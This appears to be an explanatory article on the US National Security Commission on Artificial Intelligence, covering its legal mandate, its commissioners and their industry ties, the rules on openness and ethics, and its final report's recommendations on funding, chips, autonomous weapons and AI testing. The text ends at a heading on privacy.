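# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018 to 2021) and Private Influence on White House Science Advice

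## How the White House and Congress get advice on AI, and where private money can enter

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 as a temporary body to advise lawmakers and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, calling for a large increase in federal spending on AI, and closed that October. Schmidt was also a major investor in technology companies, and according to press reports, some of his philanthropic money indirectly helped pay people working in the White House science office. Watchdog groups and senators from both parties have since asked whether private wealth shaped the advice the government received.

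### The President's own advisers

President Nixon abolished the earlier White House advisory structure, which had existed at each President's discretion, so Congress established the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, the science office) by law in 1976. Blevins (2023) describes this history in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, the non-partisan research staff of Congress.

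The office advises and coordinates. Each year it works with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to set research priorities for federal agencies, and it comments on the agencies' spending plans while they negotiate with OMB. The President, the Cabinet and the OMB director make the final choices. The science office has published general AI frameworks such as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022), five principles for the design and use of automated systems. The White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* lists AI among the technologies on which the office's director now leads White House efforts.

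The director and the President's science adviser are separate posts, though one person can hold both and people often treat the titles as one. The President nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, needs no confirmation and may have closer access to the President. The distinction affects how far Congress can question the person, because administrations have argued that close presidential advisers are immune from compelled testimony. The only court to address that claim directly rejected it. Arati Prabhakar held both posts under President Biden from September 2022, but the director in President Trump's first term did not hold the adviser's title. Michael Kratsios now holds both posts. *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) discusses him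 as director, and *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026) gives his title as adviser.

The science office has little money for such a wide remit. Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, and the President's budget request for that year included 46 full-time posts. OMB had 469 in 2021. Yet a staff list from October 2022 named 136 people. The office makes up the difference with people whose pay comes wholly or partly from elsewhere. Detailees are civil servants on loan from other agencies. Fellows are scientists and engineers who usually come for a year, often on a salary from an academic society or a foundation. Others come from universities, state governments or non-profits on temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

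Blevins reports that, by the office's own count, 71 people worked there in February 2020, including 34 detailees, 4 people on IPA assignments and 5 fellows. Borrowed staff therefore made up well over half the office, but most of them were on another federal agency's payroll. By February 2023, the office had not published such a breakdown for the Biden years, which is one reason the dispute over outside pay was hard to settle.

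Advice from outside the government comes mainly through the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). George H. W. Bush set it up by executive order in 1990, and every President since has re-established it. Although it is a standing committee, each President decides its size and picks its members. Members receive travel expenses but no pay, and the Department of Energy covers the running costs, which were $366,000 in fiscal 2022.

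President Biden's council had 27 members in late 2022. President Trump ordered a new one in January 2025 and named the first 13 of up to 24 members in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted a single university researcher among the 13. Another member, Safra Catz of the software company Oracle, had served on the commission that Schmidt chaired. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) was still announcing the council's first meeting.

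### A commission that Congress creates

Congress can also create commissions to advise it. No statute defines a "congressional commission", but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) gives a working definition with five elements: Congress establishes the body, it exists for a limited time, it advises or commemorates, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. Congress has created more than 170 such commissions since 1989. Most study a policy problem, write a report and disband. These policy commissions cannot put their own recommendations into effect.

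| | Science office | President's council | Congressional commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Congress, by the act of 1976 | Each President, by executive order | Congress, usually by statute |
| Who picks the people at the top | The President; the Senate confirms the director | The President | Members of Congress, wholly or in part |
| Who receives the advice | The President | The President | Congress, and usually the President too |
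| How long it lasts | Permanently | As long as Presidents renew it | Until the end date in its statute |
| Who pays | Congress, with other bodies paying borrowed staff | The Department of Energy | It varies with the statute |

A commission can give legislators knowledge that their own staff lack, take up a subject that cuts across the committees of Congress, and lend its proposals the prestige of well-known members. But people with enough standing in a field to make a report credible often have a stake in that field. The Congressional Research Service lists among the standard criticisms of commissions that their members may bring "their own agendas, biases, and pressures" and are not accountable to voters.

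The defence budget, not Schmidt, paid for the commission, though he chaired it and later financed its successor. Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, reported that the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law that created the commission, set aside $10 million in fiscal 2019 funds for it. If private interests influenced the commission, they did so through its members and the firms they worked for.

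### The rules on openness and ethics

Two laws on openness and one category of federal employment come up in almost every part of the dispute.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs committees that the President or an agency sets up, or actually controls, and that include at least one person who is not a regular federal employee. The President's council is the sort of committee the law is meant to cover. Congress passed the act after finding that such committees had multiplied with little scrutiny; a Senate report of the time warned of "subjective influence not in the public interest". According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a committee's membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents, and the committee must announce its meetings in the *Federal Register* at least 15 days ahead, hold them in public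 unless a legal exemption applies, let the public inspect its records, and have a federal official at every meeting. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal 2023.

FACA has gaps, some of them large. Congress may exempt a committee in the statute that creates it. The act does not cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, and members may meet privately to gather facts or draft papers for a later public session. The act also excludes any group that the executive branch does not manage or control. A think tank that sends the White House proposals written on its own initiative therefore does not have to give the public notice of its meetings or release minutes, even if officials follow its proposals closely.

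Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request records that a federal agency already holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as those for classified material or personal privacy. The act does not require agencies to write new documents or explain their actions, and it does not cover Congress or private organisations. A lawsuit addressed whether FACA and FOIA applied to the commission itself (see "Was the commission open to the public? The lawsuit over its meetings and records").

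A special government employee is someone who works for the government, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category for people whose main job is elsewhere. Warren and Stansbury (2025), in *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, a summary of a bill to tighten the rules, put the number of these employees at roughly 40,000, about 97 per cent of them on advisory committees. Most of the limits on outside jobs and income that bind regular staff do not apply to them, but the central prohibition does. Without an exemption or a waiver, they may not take part in a government matter that directly affects their own finances, or those of certain people and organisations connected with them.

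GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives the example of a special government employee who works for a company that bids for federal transport contracts. A second agency wants to borrow this person for a post with access to data on the company's competitors. If the agency decided that this access would directly and predictably affect the employee's finances, the employee could not do the main work of the post while staying with the company, unless an exemption or waiver applied. This restriction would apply even though the employee had not misused anything.

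This rule does not cover advisory committee members whom an agency appoints as "representatives", who speak openly for an industry, a trade union or some other group. Representatives are not government employees, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. If two executives from the same company sit on different committees, one may therefore have to disclose shareholdings while the other does not. The difference is defensible because a representative's allegiance is public, whereas Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that a special government employee must exercise independent judgment on the government's behalf. But nobody can say whether a member broke a rule without first checking that member's legal status.

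### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt joined Google in 2001 and was its chief executive until 2011, then its executive chairman and later a technical adviser, according to Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. He was still chief executive when he joined the President's council in 2009, where he served until 2017. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense on technology, from 2016 to 2020, and the congressional commission throughout its existence. He held advisory posts continuously for about twelve years, under three Presidents.

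In 2017 Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture organised as a company rather than a charity. He remained an investor throughout his time advising the government, and *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists his stakes in several AI and defence firms. The objection is that he was advising the government on a technology while holding a financial interest in it. Winters was counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which sued the commission over its secrecy, and wrote as an opponent of the commission's approach to AI, but the objection does not depend on that opposition.

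### Four routes

"Private influence" refers to several different things in this dispute, and critics tend to conflate them. Private money or interests can reach federal advice by at least four routes, each subject to different rules. The existence of a route does not show that anything changed because of it. The sections on influence and on distortion address the harder question of whether anything did, and "The same routes under other donors and another administration" covers cases beyond Schmidt.

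A member of an advisory body may own assets whose value depends on the advice. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this concern about Schmidt in December 2022. Her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022) put his and his business partners' investments in AI companies at more than $2 billion, and also cited the commission's call for federal AI spending of $32 billion a year by 2026. These figures show that the advice and the portfolio overlapped, but not which companies gained, by how much, or whether Schmidt had disclosed the holdings or stepped aside from particular decisions. The section "Conflict of interest: what the commissioners owned and what they had to disclose" checks this route against the documents.

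Members' employers can also influence their advice. Inside Defense reported at the time of the appointments that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would serve on the commission, alongside former security officials and academics. An executive with few shares may still depend on the company for salary and career, and may share its outlook without noticing. FACA's balance requirement can address some of this influence where disclosure cannot, because it concerns the mix of viewpoints on a panel. There is a real argument for including these executives, since much of the practical knowledge of AI was held inside a few large firms and a panel without them would have known less. "What the commission was: its legal mandate, members and working life" describes the members, and the section on conflict of interest examines what their employers stood to gain.

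Outside money can also pay the salary of a person who works inside the government. Unlike a commission member, such a person may help draft policy day by day. This is the worry about the science office. Blevins cites Politico reports that Schmidt's money indirectly paid two people while they were at the office, one of them its chief of staff, for six weeks. Blevins also cites congressional auditors' finding that IPA assignments help agencies fill gaps in technical skill. "Officials paid from outside: Schmidt Futures and the White House science office" examines how many people were involved, who paid them and what they worked on.

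In the remaining route, a donor funds an organisation outside the government, whose staff write reports and draft proposals that officials are free to use or ignore. Universities, trade associations and campaign groups all work this way. FACA does not cover organisations that the government does not control, and FOIA covers only the copies and correspondence that end up in an agency's files. The example here is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded in October 2021 to continue the commission's work with private funding. Winters notes that the commission's vice chair, Robert Work, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, joined him. "When the commission became a private project" examines what changed once the public rules no longer applied.

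## What the commission was: its legal mandate, members and working life

The commission began as a House bill, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, which Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, introduced on 20 March 2018. Congress took up the idea in section 1051 of that year's defence act.

The main change during the legislative process was in who would pick the members. Stefanik's bill had 11 seats. The Secretary of Defense would have filled three, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee would have filled two apiece. A Senate bill had 15 seats, including one for the Secretary of Commerce to fill, and the final law followed this wider design. The chair and senior minority member of six committees, which handle armed services, intelligence and commerce in the two chambers, chose one commissioner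 each. The Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce one. Defence appointers, who would have filled every seat under Stefanik's bill, filled six of the 15 under the final law.

### What section 1051 said

Congress set up the commission as an independent body in the executive branch. Its members served for the life of the commission and counted as federal employees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted these provisions in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) because the lawsuit concerned the commission's legal status.

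The court held that the commission was subject to FOIA because it was part of the executive branch (see "Was the commission open to the public? The lawsuit over its meetings and records"). The U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), the founding text of a later sister commission with 12 members, placed that commission in the legislative branch instead.

The commissioners were federal employees, so they did not sit as "representatives" of an industry, even if they ran technology companies. The ethics rules that came with this status are covered in "Conflict of interest: what the commissioners owned and what they had to disclose".

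The commission's main task was to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. Congress listed subjects for it to cover, including American competitiveness, ways to encourage investment in research, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, and standards for sharing data. Stefanik's bill had five alternative definitions of AI, broad enough to include machine learning, software agents and robots.

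This wording matters to the question of private influence because Congress chose it before anyone had appointed Schmidt or the other commissioners. Since Congress had asked how to advance AI and encourage investment in it, the commission was likely to call for more AI and more spending whoever its members were. But the mandate left the members real discretion over how much spending to recommend, and on what.

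The commission had little formal power. It could only make recommendations, and the court found no sign that the commission could issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). It depended on what agencies and companies were willing to tell it.

### Money, staff and gifts

Stefanik's bill had already set a ceiling of $10 million on the commission's funding. A comptroller's memo that the Department of Defense (2020) released to the Electronic Privacy Information Center shows that the full sum was transferred from various defence accounts. It is not clear that Congress ever added to it, even after giving the commission another year.

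The commission cost the public more than $10 million, because it also received help in kind. LittleSis, a database of links between business and government, quotes an official statement that the Defense Department agreed to help with human resources, office space and contracting so that work could start quickly. Federal agencies could also lend staff free of charge because the commission was a "temporary organization", which the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines as a body that Congress or the President sets up for a specific study, for no more than three years.

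The same provision allows a temporary organisation to accept volunteer services from advisers, experts and its own members. The head of the organisation must supervise volunteers as closely as paid staff and check that they have suitable credentials. While they do the work, volunteers count as federal employees under the criminal law on conflicts of interest.

The provision on temporary organisations has no clause permitting gifts of money, and neither did Stefanik's bill. Federal bodies generally need express permission from Congress to accept donations, so direct funding from a donor would have required some other legal authority. Donating time was easier, because an employer could, in principle, keep paying someone who volunteered for the commission. Several commissioners kept their company jobs while they served.

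### From the first meeting to the last report

Congress created the commission on 13 August 2018 and wanted a first report by February 2019, according to *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*, an article in the defence trade publication C4ISRNET. The commission began work only in March 2019, after that deadline had passed, and issued its initial report in July.

In its first months the commission visited technology companies, universities and non-profit groups, consulted allied embassies and took briefings from federal agencies. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, ran the staff. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), published that November, offered preliminary judgments but explicitly no final recommendations or dollar figures. It grouped the government's tasks under research, military and intelligence uses, talent, the protection of American technology, and cooperation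 with allies. Researchers disagreed widely about when machines might match people across all intellectual tasks, and the commission chose to concentrate on "narrow" systems that perform particular jobs.

All the commissioners agreed on the seven principles in the interim report. Among these were that American leadership in AI was a national security priority, that the government urgently needed to adopt AI for national security, and that it needed help from industry and academia. Having agreed that the government should adopt AI, the commissioners worked mostly on how it should do so after November 2019.

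The original law would have closed the commission in October 2020. In June 2019, about three months after the commission began work, the House version of the next defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), already had a section on extending the commission's term. The final act for fiscal 2020 gave the commission one more year and required another interim report by December 2020 and the final report by March 2021.

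The commission began making recommendations before those dates. In September 2020 Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that AI was moving too fast for a commission to withdraw for a year and then publish. They had decided, in coordination with the House and Senate armed services committees, to issue recommendations throughout 2020, and had made more than 80 so far. Some of these were already in the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act. The commission also published a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic.

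The commission was close to its sponsors. Stefanik was by then the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard the testimony, and the commissioners thanked her and the Democratic chairman, James Langevin, for advancing their proposals. In the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, the chair introduces the witnesses as members of "a commission created by this committee". These ties gave the commission an unusually direct way to get its proposals into legislation, but they also meant that the lawmakers questioning the commissioners had a stake in their success.

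The final report appeared on 1 March 2021. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) gives its length as 752 pages. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, all the commissioners agreed to the report and would spend the commission's remaining months helping Congress and the President carry out its recommendations. The publicly funded advisory body thus spent its last seven months working to get its own advice adopted, and closed on 1 October 2021. Its official records were to go to the National Archives, according to a request for public comments on partnerships between government and business (NSCAI, 2020).

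### The 15 commissioners

NSCAI's list of members shows who nominated every member except Kenneth Ford. Inside Defense reported at the time of the appointments that Senator Bill Nelson chose him. The members' posts come from the Inside Defense report and from NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to its final report.

| Commissioner | Main post while serving | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Co-founder, Schmidt Futures; former chief executive of Google | Mac Thornberry, Republican chair, House Armed Services |
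| Robert Work (vice chair) | Owner, TeamWork, a defence consultancy; former Deputy Secretary of Defense | Jack Reed, senior Democrat, Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes, Republican chair, House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, Jet Propulsion Laboratory (NASA) | Adam Schiff, senior Democrat, House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Principal, MLC Strategies; former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Frank Pallone, senior Democrat, House Energy and Commerce |
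| Christopher Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, a venture fund with CIA backing | Mark Warner, senior Democrat, Senate Intelligence |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Bill Nelson, senior Democrat, Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune, Republican chair, Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Head of research labs, later chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Adam Smith, senior Democrat, House Armed Services |
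| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden, Republican chair, House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross, Secretary of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International, a research institute | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |
| Jason Matheny | Director of a technology policy centre, Georgetown University | Richard Burr, Republican chair, Senate Intelligence |
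| Katharina McFarland | Chair of an army research board, National Academies; former Assistant Secretary of Defense | Jim Inhofe, Republican chair, Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |

Darby was Warner's second choice. Inside Defense reported that Warner had first named Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democratic senator, but withdrew the nomination after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. The change left the commission without a sitting member of Congress.

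Four of the 15 commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud or AI services to the government: Catz at Oracle, Horvitz at Microsoft, Jassy at Amazon and Moore at Google. With Schmidt, who had led Google for a decade, they made up a third of the panel. Two more had current roles at defence firms. McFarland was a director of the contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile division. Louie sat on the board of the satellite company Maxar and, when he was appointed, on technical advisory boards at Lockheed Martin and Google.

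Griffiths and Matheny worked at universities. Chien, Ford and Mark worked at research institutes or laboratories, although Mark's division at SRI also licensed technology and created companies, including Siri. No member joined from a full-time post in a federal department. Chien came closest, at a NASA laboratory that is part of the California Institute of Technology. Work, McFarland, Clyburn and Matheny had recently left senior federal posts. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office.

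No commissioner's main job was at a civil liberties, consumer, labour or human rights organisation. Louie chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, and Clyburn had spent nearly nine years at the communications regulator working in part on access for poor and rural communities. Both had connections to civil society, but neither served on the commission as an advocate for people on whom the government might use AI.

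### Was the membership balanced?

Under FACA, balanced membership means a fair mix of viewpoints for the committee's work. The act sets no quotas by employer, and a panel on military AI need not resemble the general population. Congress valued advisory committees because they supply "expert advice, ideas, and diverse opinions", so expertise alone does not meet the balance requirement.

The commission had good party balance. Republican and Democratic committee leaders chose six members each, and members of President Trump's Cabinet chose the other three. The members' professional backgrounds were also fairly varied, and the commission described itself as a diverse group of "technologists, business executives, academic leaders, and national security professionals".

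The companies had technical knowledge to offer, and private firms also held much of the computing power and data that AI research required, as Schmidt and colleagues pointed out to Congress. Another argument for including the companies was that executives from rival firms could check one another. Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract when Jassy and Catz joined, so neither was likely to let the other slant a recommendation towards its own products. But this check works only where the companies' interests diverge, and both stood to gain if the government bought more cloud computing.

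The panel was weaker in its range of views on whether and how far the government should adopt AI. That is defensible for its central task, because Congress had asked how to advance the technology, and a member who wanted to slow it down would have been at odds with the assignment. But the mandate also included ethics and the risks of military use. On those subjects, a civil liberties lawyer or a specialist in the laws of war would have had relevant expertise and perhaps a different view, and the panel could have added one without removing any engineers.

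The commission sought outside views through consultation. Its final report describes talks with ethicists, academics and civil society groups, and its interim report lists many of the organisations it had met by then. Consultation can bring facts and objections to members' attention, but the organisations consulted had no vote on the text. Companies could also have contributed as witnesses, but four of them had executives serving as commissioners. The commissioners' unanimity is also weaker evidence of sound advice than it would have been if the panel had included a committed sceptic.

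It is hard to blame any one person for the gap, because four people each chose one of the four company executives. They were the Republican chairs of two House committees, a senior House Democrat and the Secretary of Defense. Each choice was easy to defend, and none of the 14 appointers was responsible for the panel as a whole. Stefanik's bill had no rule about members' backgrounds that might have corrected for this. When Congress later created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, it had one official, the Secretary of Commerce, choose the members, and it required a range of perspectives that included civil rights and disability rights organisations.

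No court ruled on whether the commission's membership was balanced, as FACA requires. A judge ruled in June 2020 that the act applied to the commission, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued over meetings and records, not the balance of its membership.

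## What the final report recommended

Congress had already seen many of the final report's proposals by the time the commissioners voted to approve it at a public meeting, which Defense One covered in *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The commission's first quarterly memo of 2020 called for doubling civilian AI research funding, and its second called for a digital service academy. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added 66 recommendations that October and called for a technology council in the White House. A complete draft of the final report followed in January 2021. The finished version combined these ideas into one strategy, which the commissioners wanted the government to adopt as a package because the parts depended on one another.

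### Chapters and Blueprints

The main text has 16 chapters in two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, technical staff in government, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers national strategy, education and immigration, research, patents, chips, export controls, alliances and related fields such as biotechnology.

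The table of contents in NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists a "Blueprint for Action" for every chapter except the fourth, on autonomous weapons. Each Blueprint breaks its chapter's proposals into tasks, names the body that should carry out each one and often gives a cost. For example, the Blueprint for chapter 11, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), recommends that Congress give the Department of Energy $25 million a year for five years to build and maintain data sets for AI research.

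The commissioners also supplied draft legislation and draft executive orders, which they hoped would help Congress and the President "move rapidly" (NSCAI, *Preface*). A legislator who liked a proposal could therefore start from a written draft. The section "Influence: which recommendations became law and whether the commission caused it" covers what Congress did with these drafts.

### The central claim

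Schmidt and Work state the commission's main conclusion in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

On defence, NSCAI argued that an attacker using AI in a cyber attack, a disinformation campaign or a swarm of drones can act faster than human operators can respond, so defenders will need AI of their own. On competition, the commissioners thought China could overtake the United States as the leading country in AI within ten years if trends did not change. They already considered China an equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications.

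Both arguments were largely forecasts. The commissioners acknowledged that attackers had so far made only limited use of AI, and NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) described some current systems as "narrow and brittle" and putting AI to use as a slog. Schmidt and Work argued for acting anyway, because a government that waits until it understands a technology may have few choices left. That is a good reason to train staff and modernise computer systems, which would be useful in most futures, but a weaker reason to spend any particular sum.

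The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, faster purchasing and budgeting, and new ways of fighting that used AI. It also meant giving up some weapons systems ill-suited to such warfare. The commission set the deadline but left the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for readiness.

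Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, called the final report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). Two executives who worked on AI professionally, one at the consultancy Booz Allen and the other at Deloitte, also praised it.

### Research funding

The commission asked Congress to double non-defence AI research funding every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Doubling every year from 2020 would reach $32 billion a year early, but the figures fit the target if the first doubling comes in fiscal 2022, the first full budget that Congress had not yet written when the report came out. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, matches this schedule by putting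 the 2025 figure at $16 billion.

The table works back from that figure to the earlier steps and shows them beside the yearly budgets that NSCAI listed for a proposed National Technology Foundation.

| Fiscal year | Non-defence AI research | National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion (actual) | – |
| 2021 | $1.5 billion (Trump administration's request) | – |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
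| 2023 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $20 billion |

Adding the two columns would count some money twice, because the foundation would have been one of several agencies spending the AI research money, and AI was one of eight technologies it would have supported. Actual non-defence AI research spending in fiscal 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS, or about a fifth of the amount the report recommended for that year.

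Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the coming years. They compared the effort to the interstate highways, for which the government committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money. The $40 billion was more likely a yearly level for the middle of the decade than a sum to spend at once, which is how The Washington Times (2021) read it. Peterson (2021), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reported a separate target of $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, and the two targets add up to $40 billion. The yearly reading is only an inference from these figures, since the letter gives no breakdown.

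Federal Budget IQ put the total of the commission's multi-year funding requests at more than $170 billion and called them aspirational, because budget limits would stop Congress from approving all of them.

The foundation was the largest new institution in the plan. The commission saw a gap between the National Science Foundation, which supports research across science and engineering, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which takes risks on new technology for military purposes. The new foundation would have paid universities, companies and non-profits to turn laboratory results into working technology. The President would have appointed its director and policy board members. The commission insisted that the money not come from existing agencies' budgets.

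The commissioners also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the computing power and data needed for the largest breakthroughs. One of their proposals was a National AI Research Resource, a shared service that would give researchers and students access to computing power, data sets and software tools. Congress had already created a task force to plan it. The commission wanted the service to use private companies' technology instead of a new government data centre. It asked for $30 million a year at first, topped up by private partners, and expected the funding to grow with the number of users. The initial $30 million was about a thousandth of the $32 billion target, which was very little for the proposal aimed most directly at the gap between big companies and everyone else. Another $600 million would have paid for 30 more university-based AI research institutes.

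The commission also wanted the government to buy more AI. It recommended that the federal office that promotes AI in other agencies look first for commercial products it could adapt, and that the Defense Department quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology firms over five years. Companies connected with the commissioners could have gained from such purchases (see "Conflict of interest: what the commissioners owned and what they had to disclose"). But the commission wanted research money to focus on 11 subjects that private investors might neglect, including testing methods, privacy protection and resistance to attack.

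### A White House council, new staff and American chips

The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President to write a national technology strategy and oversee its execution. Schmidt and Work compared it to the National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy for the President. The science office would still have helped coordinate research budgets across agencies, but the new council would have taken over overall strategy. The commission reasoned that decisions about AI involve security, economics and science at once, and no existing White House body was responsible for all three.

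The commission considered a shortage of skilled people the biggest obstacle to using AI in government. It proposed a Digital Service Academy to train future federal employees, a civilian reserve through which people in industry and universities could work for the government, and a Digital Corps to organise technologists already in government service. It also recommended that Congress pass a new National Defense Education Act, with a one-time appropriation of $8.2 billion for school programmes, retraining and thousands of university fellowships.

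Training takes years, so the commission also wanted to attract more people from abroad. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists the commission's immigration proposals, which included doubling the number of employment-based green cards (permanent residence permits), creating visas for entrepreneurs, and giving a green card to everyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. The commission also wanted stricter visa vetting to prevent risky research collaborations. Unless kept narrow, this vetting could drive away the researchers the other proposals were meant to attract.

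The case for making chips in the United States depended less on predictions about AI. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, 110 miles from China, made most of the world's cutting-edge chips, and that a recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. They put the federal investment needed to revive domestic production at "perhaps $35 billion". Defense Daily's *Commission Calls For Doubling AI R&D Spending* reported around $30 billion over five years, from the draft Blueprint. The goal was to have several domestic sources of advanced chips and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. The commission also recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate their export controls on equipment for making advanced chips.

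### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It concluded in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that a well-designed and well-tested weapon could comply with the laws of war, provided that a human commander or operator authorised its use. It considered the Pentagon's existing procedures capable of ensuring this and found little evidence that America's rivals had equally rigorous ones. Requiring a person to authorise a weapon's use is looser than requiring approval of every target.

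In its draft report, the commission argued that autonomous weapons could be more precise and so cause fewer accidental civilian deaths, but it also warned that badly designed systems could escalate a conflict. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control specialists that nobody can trust fully autonomous weapons to follow the law. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, objected that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would encourage arms races, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*.

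Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* describes a middle position that the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested to the commission. It would strictly limit the types of autonomous weapon that armies could use and the situations they could use them in, and would require people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. This proposal did not depend on settling whether machines could ever follow the laws of war. The commission agreed that places with many civilians called for tighter constraints, but left those constraints to military procedure and international standards.

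The commission said that only human beings should authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to declare this publicly and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The declaration would have restated existing American policy, under which the President must explicitly authorise any nuclear strike. The commission still saw a role for AI in early warning and in checking for false alarms.

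The commission expected a treaty banning autonomous weapons to be hard to enforce and said that nobody yet had the technical means to verify limits on AI weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch either, but it favoured that pledge because even an unverified promise might reduce fear of a sudden attack. The difference is easier to understand given that the United States would give up nothing by promising to follow its own nuclear policy, whereas a ban would take away weapons that the commission wanted it to have. The commission also recommended research into ways of verifying future arms control agreements, which could weaken its own objection to a treaty over time.

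### Testing AI systems

The commission argued that officials should use an AI system only when they had good grounds to expect it to work. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* explains that ordinary software testing falls short because AI systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, the limits of what they can handle are hard to predict, and attackers can exploit their weaknesses. People may also trust a system too much or too little, so testers have to study how the operator and the system perform together.

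The commission concluded that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) later quoted this conclusion. The commission recommended that the Defense Department test systems continuously instead of once before use, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, provide performance measures and keep them up to date.

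The commission also wanted each agency critical to national security, and each branch of the armed forces, to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time, only the Defense Department had one. Agencies would have to audit their systems, review the riskiest ones and hear complaints from people affected by them. NIST's standards would not stop an agency from using a system that performed badly unless someone with authority over the agency made the standards compulsory.

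### Privacy and civil liberties

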